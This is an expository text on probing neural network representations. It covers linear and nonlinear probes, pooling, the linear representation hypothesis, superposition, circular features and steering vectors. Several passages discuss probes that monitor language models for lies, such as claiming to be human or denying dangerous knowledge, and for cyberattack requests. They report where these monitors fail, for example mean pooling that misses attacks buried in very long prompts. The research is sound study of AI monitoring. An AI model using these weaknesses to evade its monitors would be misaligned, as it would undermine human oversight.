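The best-known case is the masked autoencoder, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021. It hides three quarters of each image's patches and learns to reconstruct them. He and colleagues compared it with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, which trains a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar vectors and different images dissimilar ones. With a medium-sized Vision Transformer, MoCo v3 reached 76.7 percent accuracy under a linear probe, and the masked autoencoder reached 68.0. After fine-tuning, which trains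 all the layers further on the labelled images, the masked autoencoder was slightly ahead, at 83.6 percent against 83.2.

With a larger network, the masked autoencoder scored 73.5 percent under a linear probe and 84.9 percent after fine-tuning. Training only the last of its 24 blocks was enough to reach 81.0 percent. The representations therefore contained most of what the task needed, but it took a nonlinear block to put it in a form that a hyperplane could use. Contrastive training compares images by dot products, so it arranges their representations in a way that suits a linear classifier, while reconstructing patches doesn't require that arrangement. A low linear score is a problem for someone who plans to use the frozen vectors directly, but not for someone who plans to fine-tune.

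Part of the deficit comes from how the probe combines the patches. A Vision Transformer produces one vector per patch, and a standard linear probe uses their average or a single summary vector. Attentive probing keeps the network frozen but learns which patches to emphasize. In its simplest form, it learns a vector q, gives each patch a weight proportional to exp(q·x), where x is the patch's representation, and applies a linear classifier to the weighted average. Xiaokang Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that attentive probing raised a masked autoencoder's accuracy by about six points but MoCo v3's by only about one. Much of the apparent lack of linear structure therefore came from averaging, which had blurred information about the object.

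Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes have the opposite problem. Enrico Vompa and colleagues (2025) tested them on abstract puzzles such as Bongard problems, in which the solver must find the rule that separates two groups of drawings. They defined the linear separability ceiling as the accuracy of a linear classifier on the model's image embeddings. Most models answered no better than this classifier. When a model does worse, its embeddings contain information that a linear classifier can read but the rest of the model fails to use.

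The word "ceiling" is misleading, though, because the limit applies only to linear readouts, and a few models exceeded it. They either refined the embeddings in later layers until the classes were easier to separate, or made decisions that no linear classifier could. Vompa and colleagues showed that further training with a contrastive loss could raise models well above the ceiling on these puzzles.

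### Curved boundaries on the same activations

For a detector, only accuracy on new inputs and the compute required matter, not whether the network or the probe computed the property. A curved boundary is therefore acceptable in principle, but how much it improves on a linear one has to be measured.

Gao and colleagues found no gain from a nonlinear probe when they compared RAPTOR, which is linear, with xRFM, a nonlinear method based on kernels, on the same last-token representations. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and data set, RAPTOR's accuracy was 86.6 percent and xRFM's was 86.4 percent. Choosing the penalty strength on validation data instead of fixing it in advance improved logistic regression by three points, so tuning the penalty mattered much more than allowing a nonlinear boundary. The comparison depends somewhat on how the data are divided. RAPTOR's lead was largest on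 CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, and the result there changed substantially when statements about the same entity could not appear in both the training and the test set.

Detecting lies by a language model is a harder test. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested them on four other kinds of deception, such as a model claiming to be human or denying that it knows how to do something dangerous. Besides logistic regression, they used a quadratic probe with the score

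w·h + h·Wh + b,

where W is a matrix of restricted rank that gives weights to products of coordinates. Both probes used the same average over the tokens of each response. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

Neither type of probe is a usable detector here. On Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, the linear probe averaged 0.47 and the quadratic probe 0.42. On Gemma-2-27B, the linear probe averaged 0.49 and the quadratic probe 0.54. Almost all of the quadratic probe's advantage on Gemma came from the denials of dangerous knowledge, where the linear probe scored well below chance and the quadratic probe scored about chance.

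The training data mattered far more than the shape of the boundary. Moustafa and colleagues also asked each model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained logistic regression on the representation of the final token. With the original training examples, the average AUROC was 0.41 on Mistral and 0.50 on Gemma. When they trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, the averages rose to 0.93 and 0.77. Within each kind of deception, then, a hyperplane often works well, but the hyperplane differs from one kind to the next. Some of these hyperplanes may separate something other than deception. For example, a probe for denials of dangerous knowledge could succeed by recognizing refusals.

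On Mistral, the original linear probe scored 0.13 to 0.14 on those denials, because it rated honest answers higher than the denials about 86 percent of the time. Reversing its sign would have made it a good detector of this one kind of lie, but knowing to do that would have required labelled examples of it.

### Pooling over tokens

Most texts have many tokens, so a detector must combine their representations into one score, a step called pooling. If a linear probe averages its scores over the tokens, the result is the score of the average representation, so the boundary is still a hyperplane. If it takes the highest token score instead, it labels a text harmless only when every token is on the harmless side. In the joint space of all the token representations, the harmless region is then an intersection of halfspaces, one for each token.

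The label of a harmful text does not show which token is responsible, so the credit assignment problem returns. Dimitrios Diochnos, Robert Sloan and György Turán proved in 2012 that fitting one halfspace to groups of points labelled this way is NP-complete. In practice, people train with averages or use gradient descent without a guarantee.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report how much pooling matters in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks from activations at a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained almost all of the probes only on short prompts, but tested them on both short prompts and prompts of up to a million tokens. The table shows percentages, and the weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

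| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 2.0 |

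The first two rows use linear probes trained in the same way. They differ only in the pooling at test time and the alarm threshold, yet the share of missed long attacks falls from 99 percent to under 2 percent. To see why, suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and is surrounded by 900,000 ordinary tokens that score −0.1 each. The average over all tokens is about −0.1, roughly what it would be without the attack, while the highest moving average is close to 10.

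Taking the highest value also explains the false alarms. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows of ten tokens. If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high by accident, about 9 percent of harmless prompts of that length trigger an alarm. These false alarms raised the linear probe's weighted error even though the probe caught nearly all the long attacks.

The attention probe learns which tokens to emphasize, like attentive probing for images. It also passes every token through a small nonlinear network first, so its lower weighted error than the linear average could come from the pooling, the network, or both. The main results include no probe that adds only the network. The third and fourth rows isolate the effect of pooling, since both probes contain the network. Restricting the attention to the best window of ten tokens cuts the missed long attacks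 from 88 percent to 3 percent. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, with 1.3 percent missed, but took 22 times as much compute.

The linear probes may also have been at a disadvantage. In additional experiments on public data sets with Gemma-2 9B, Kramár and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.814 for their own linear probe, 0.944 for the logistic regression of an earlier study, and 0.975 for their attention probe. They attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings they had chosen for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. A better-trained linear classifier therefore achieves most of the gain from 0.814 to 0.975. If similar settings held back the linear probes for Gemini, the table exaggerates the benefit of more complex probes.

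Even the most elaborate of these probes needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute it takes to classify each prompt with a language model, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Using a probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the uncertain ones gave a lower error than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

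## Concepts in language models: straight directions and curved shapes

Linear probes are easiest to justify if a network gives each concept its own direction, so that a representation's extent along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do this. It grew out of work on word vectors, where king − man + woman is close to queen, as if adding one fixed vector turned male words into female ones. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that named the hypothesis in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also point out that the early evidence depended heavily on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one collection but less than 30 percent in a larger one.

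### Strong, weak and testable versions

The strong version holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, where a feature is any property of the input that the network keeps track of. A single counterexample refutes it. The weak version holds that some features are directions, and no experiment can refute that, because a feature that fails the test may simply not be one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose a version that can only be stated after fixing:

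- the network and the layer
- the feature, with a rule that gives its correct value for every input
- the distribution of inputs
- a loss and a tolerance ε.

The feature is linearly represented if, for some matrix W and vector b, the average loss of Wh + b is at most ε, where h is the representation. With the zero-one loss, this means some linear probe has an error rate of at most ε. The average is over the whole distribution, so a separator that has only memorized a training set does not count. The definition is still too loose if the distribution covers fewer inputs than the layer has dimensions.

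Whether the network uses the feature is again a separate claim, and supporting it takes an intervention on the representation.

### The Othello model

The Othello network from the discussion of linear probes looked like a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small transformer on sequences of legal moves to predict which moves could come next, without ever showing it a board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), nonlinear probes recovered the contents of each square from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

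In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels to show whether each piece belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). All the probes also had to detect empty squares.

| Layer, counting from 0 | Linear, black or white | Nonlinear, black or white | Linear, mine or yours |
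| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62.2% | 63.4% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels differ by an XOR, since black pieces are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. A piece is black exactly when the product st is +1. If the representation has one direction for s and another for t, the four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram, with black on one diagonal and white on the other, so no hyperplane separates them. The 75 percent accuracy is what we would expect from a probe that recognizes every empty square and guesses the color of the rest, because about half of the squares are empty on average over a game.

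The result depends on the data as well as the labels. On odd moves, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for "black" trained and tested only on those moves should do as well as one for "mine".

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the vector for "mine" to the representations to flip an opponent's piece, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it, slightly fewer than the 0.12 that Li's team had achieved with a more complicated edit based on nonlinear probes. When they erased a piece instead, the average was 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer Othello model also has a linear representation of the board, but changing it did not have the expected effect on the model's moves.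 A four-layer model behaved like the original.

The hypothesis held here once the labels were changed, but a suitable change of labels could make it hold almost anywhere. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A new description is more convincing if it also predicts how the model will behave after an intervention, as "mine" and "yours" did.

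### Why training might favor directions

One reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions is that the next layer starts with a linear map, which can read a direction in a single step. Proofs also show that softmax and cross-entropy encourage linear structure, but Lee and colleagues note that these proofs cover only the final layer, while in experiments, linear structure is usually clearest in the middle of the network.

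*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* considers a network that must pass combinations of input features through a narrow layer. In the simplest case, how well the layer preserves a combination depends on the product of how common it is in the data and how useful it is for predicting the next token. In general, the theory identifies a subspace, not individual named features. The directions it favors were the most readable in artificial tasks, trained transformers and pretrained language models.

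Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, tracked how directions change during training. Suppose the inputs are red or blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for shape, and the same subtraction for blue circles and squares gives a second direction. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the two. If α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colors.

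The value of α determines how well a probe transfers. If a probe for shape learns from red examples only, and its scores on blue examples are roughly Gaussian, its error on the blue ones is about

Φ(−α‖u‖/(2σ)),

where u is the blue shape direction, σ is the spread of the scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ‖u‖ = 4σ, the error is 2.3 percent for α = 1, 16 percent for α = 0.5 and 50 percent for α = 0.

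Only the part of the representation that depends on the XOR of shape and color can make the two directions differ. Let ν_x be the strength of this part relative to the shape part in the inputs, and ν_y the same ratio in the targets. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, Yang and colleagues proved that α ends at

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If the targets are separate labels for shape and color, ν_y is zero and α reaches 1 for any inputs. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, α reaches only 0.67. Deeper networks give the targets more weight, so nine hidden layers raise α to 0.90. The targets in next-token prediction are noisier than hand-made labels, so ν_y need not be close to zero.

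The proof assumes a symmetric data set and an output layer that is always at its optimum, so it is only a rough guide to language models. An extension to very wide nonlinear networks predicts that activation functions such as ReLU weaken the alignment or leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4, an open language model, by replacing one GELU activation function with the identity function. Alignment rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

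### Frequency, and the risk of finding only what linear tools can find

Repetition in the training data also seems to matter. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted one affine map from the subject's middle-layer representation to the answer's final representation. They then used the map to edit subject representations and measured how often the model switched to the intended answer.

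This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. It averaged over 90 percent for relations whose pairs appeared together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B's. Each OLMo model's threshold was the same early and late in training. The study did not vary the frequencies experimentally, so the link may not be causal.

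Merullo and colleagues also suggest that common concepts may not be more linear, only easier to find with current methods. This doubt applies to the whole field, because many researchers search with linear probes and report what they find. For the relation between stars and their constellations, the linear method captures only part of how the model retrieves what it knows. After seeing a few examples, OLMo-7B correctly named a given star's constellation 84 percent of the time, but edits with the affine map succeeded only 44 percent of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

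### Representation without access

A linear classifier may be unable to recover a network's features even if the network stores each one as a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear access. In a linear representation, the activation vector h is a sum Σzᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. Linear access also requires a probe vector bᵢ for each feature such that bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ.

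A representation can be a weighted sum of features even when a linear classifier cannot recover all of them. Suppose three features, each 0 or 1, are stored in a single number h = z₁ + 2z₂ + 4z₃, so their representation vectors are just the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Each whole number from 0 to 7 comes from exactly one combination, so a short program can recover all three features. A linear classifier on h, however, can only apply a threshold. A threshold at 3.5 recovers z₃, but no threshold recovers z₁, which is 1 when h is odd and 0 when h is even.

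A feature's representation vector and probe vector can also point in different directions. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) then read both features perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. In steering, adding the representation vector (1, 0) to h raises "cat" by 1 and does not change "happy", but adding the probe vector (1, −1) raises "cat" by 2 and lowers "happy" by 1. If all the vectors have length 1 and the readout is nearly exact, the two vectors of each feature must nearly coincide.

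### Superposition and its price

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. For example, three features fit in a plane if their vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. If each vector is also the probe for its feature, a single active feature scores 1 and the other two score −½. If two are active, they score ½ each and the third scores −1. A threshold of ¼ classifies all three features correctly when at most two are active. When all three are active, the vectors sum to zero, which is the same representation as when none are active.

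The number of dimensions needed thus depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose there are m features in total and at most k are active. For a fixed accuracy, Garg and colleagues compare two cases:

- If any method of decoding is allowed, a number of dimensions of order k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing.
- If the decoder must be linear, a number of order k² log m is enough, and at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

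Requiring linear access therefore makes the dimension grow almost as the square of k. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function after each linear readout does not change this.

Random vectors achieve the upper limit. Each aᵢ has entries of ±1/√d chosen by coin tosses and serves as its own probe. Every aᵢ·aᵢ is then 1, and the other dot products are small when d is large. If they are all below 1/(2k) in absolute value, the k active features together add less than ½ to the score of any inactive feature, and each active feature still scores more than ½. A threshold of ½ therefore reads every yes-or-no feature correctly. A standard bound on sums of coin tosses shows that such vectors exist when d exceeds 16k² ln m. For a million features, about 3,500 dimensions are enough when four are active, and about 22,000 when ten are.

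The lower limit takes three steps:

1. The dot products bᵢ·aⱼ form an m-by-m table of rank at most d, with values near 1 on the diagonal. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table of low rank cannot have only tiny values off the diagonal, and this holds for every large sub-table too. Any large group of features therefore contains two that interfere.
2. Turán's theorem on graphs turns this into a count. If every large group contains an interfering pair, there must be so many pairs that some probe picks up noticeable interference from at least 2k other features.
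3. At least k of these interfere with the same sign. When those k are active together, their effects add up and spoil the reading.

These limits cover the worst possible set of active features. A typical set is easier to read because interference from random vectors mostly cancels, so its size is about √(k/d) instead of growing in proportion to k. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, 40 of them active at random, a threshold of ½ gives fewer than one error on average. With 100 active, it gives about 700. A layer can thus hold a huge number of features in linearly readable form, but only if few are active on each input. The next layer also can't read all the features at once, because a few thousand neurons perform only a few thousand readouts.

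Superposition is also a common explanation for why single neurons seem to respond to unrelated concepts. Two studies found less of this mixing than researchers had assumed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neither finding rules out superposition, which works best when the features that share dimensions are rarely active together.

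### Circles, helices and layered codes

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found concepts that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Covering a circle takes many similar directions, so they grouped the directions by similarity and examined the shape each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each form a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months. A linear tool can therefore reveal a curved shape if researchers examine groups of directions, not just single ones.

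To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The team then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire representation. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a 2026 finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

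A circle lies in a flat plane, and a linear map can recover its two coordinates. Engels and colleagues therefore still call it linear in one sense, and reject only the claim that every concept has a single direction. They object to describing the circle as two separate linear features because its coordinates are not independent. Knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no rotation of the plane removes this dependence.

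Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models place numbers on a generalized helix, which combines a straight coordinate with circles. A threshold on the straight coordinate can separate numbers greater than 50 from the rest, but no threshold on it separates odd numbers from even ones. The circles make repeating properties like this readable. On a circle that repeats every two steps, all the even numbers share one point and all the odd numbers share the opposite one.

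To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix for the sum, by what Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. The name comes from adding angles, as in

cos(p + q) = cos p cos q − sin p sin q.

This formula multiplies coordinates of the two inputs, which a linear map cannot do. Although the shape makes properties of each number easy to read linearly, the model still needs nonlinear layers to do the arithmetic.

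Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a more radical exception in 2024, in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary. When trained to repeat a sequence, the smallest networks stored the tokens at different positions at different orders of magnitude, like the layers of an onion, instead of in different directions. In an idealized version with two tokens and two positions, A counts as 1 in the first position and 0.1 in the second, and B always counts as 0. The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB then become 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0. A threshold at 0.5 separates the sequences that start with A from those that start with B, but no single threshold separates those that end with A (1.1 and 0.1) from those that end with B (1.0 and 0). Larger networks in the same study learned linear representations.

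*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 Anthropic study of counting, found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. The model needs this count to start a new line at the right point, and some attention heads rotate the curve so that the count can be compared with the line's maximum width. Because the curve bends, a single hyperplane can cut off one bend and pick out a middle range of counts. If the counts lay on a straight line, a hyperplane could only pick out those above or below some value.

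### What a line can pick out of a circle

If the 12 months are spaced equally around a circle in a plane, a line crosses the circle at most twice, so the months on its positive side always form an unbroken run. A run can start at any of the 12 months and contain 1 to 11 months, which gives 132 runs. Adding the two cases in which all or none of the months are on the positive side makes 134, which matches Cover's formula. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to label the 12 months, so a line can produce about 3 percent of them.

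Many natural categories are among the 134. Winter, the first half of the year and the months whose English names contain an "r" (September to April) are all unbroken runs. But the months with 31 days form five separate runs, and the odd-numbered months form six. A probe restricted to this plane would fail on both of these categories, although the position on the circle determines the month exactly.

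The readable categories are not equally easy. On a circle of radius 1, a run of L months has a largest possible margin of

sin 15° × sin(15° × L).

That is 0.26 for half the year but 0.07 for a single month, so it takes much less noise to interfere with recognizing July than with distinguishing summer and autumn from winter and spring.

With more dimensions, a linear probe can read more categories. As with the hospital codes, adding coordinates that go around the circle twice, three times and so on up to r times lets a hyperplane pick out any set of at most r runs. The months with 31 days form five runs, so they need ten dimensions. A real layer has thousands, so if a study has only one fixed vector per month, a linear probe on the whole layer will probably separate the 31-day months by small differences outside the plane. This result means little unless the probe also works on sentences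 not used to train it.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the preceding text affects a weekday's representation, using 49,678 web page excerpts that end in the name of a day. In the plane of Llama 3.1 8B's weekday circle, the representations of any one day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighboring days were 0.90 radii apart, so a fixed line would misclassify many of them. Most of the scatter came from the context shifting all seven days together. Subtracting the average over each excerpt's seven versions, which differ only in the final day, reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters.

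### Steering on a curve

If a concept is a direction, adding one vector changes it in the same way for every input. This doesn't hold for a concept arranged on a circle. If January is at (1, 0) and each later month is 30 degrees further around, the vector that moves January exactly to February doesn't move any other month to the next one. The table shows the vector's effect on four months.

| Starting month | Intended result | Angle after adding the vector | Nearest month | Distance from center |
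| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January (0°) | February | 30° | February | 1.00 |
| April (90°) | May | 95° | April | 1.51 |
| July (180°) | August | 156° | June | 1.24 |
| October (270°) | November | 255° | September or October | 0.52 |

When the months lie on a circle, the vector that moves January to February moves July roughly back to June. Starting from January, no multiple of this vector gets past 105 degrees, halfway between April and May, and large multiples land far outside the circle. Averaging the one-month steps over all the months gives zero, because the 12 steps around the circle cancel out.

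Adding a single vector can still steer any month to summer. A vector of length 2 in the direction of July moves every month to a point whose nearest month is June, July or August. Moving every month forward by one requires a rotation, which means multiplying by a matrix instead of adding a vector. The affine maps that Merullo and colleagues fitted could represent that rotation exactly, so "the next month" can be a linear relation even though no single direction corresponds to it.

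Following the curve avoids the problem in principle, but the stretches between known points may not mean anything. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth ring through the seven weekday averages, moved representations around it at a steady pace in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the output. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output, where little computation remains to sharpen the transitions.

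The positions between neighboring days on the ring do not seem to represent the time of day. Mentioning a clock time in a sentence shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far along a separate direction for early and late changed the prediction by one to two hours. The same token's representation thus contains a ring of seven points for the day and something close to a straight direction for the time. Days are discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous concepts such as color.

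Steering is also unreliable for more complex behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 data sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. The steering vector for each behavior is the average difference between the activations for answers that show the behavior and answers that do not. Earlier work had found that such vectors shift many behaviors in the intended direction on average, but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs.

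Steering vectors tended to be more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, the same kind of alignment that α measures for shapes in two colors. They also tended to be more reliable when the two groups of answers were well separated along the vector. Changing the style of the training prompts noticeably changed the vectors' directions, but performance stayed about the same.

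Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple for behaviors with nonlinear representations. The months fit this explanation, since the 12 steps from one month to the next all have different directions. But the differences could also disagree without a curve, if the examples were noisy or if a data set mixed several behaviors, each with its own straight direction. Fitting a separate vector for each type of input could help with a curve or a mixture of behaviors, but if the cause were pure noise, splitting the data would only make the vectors less accurate.
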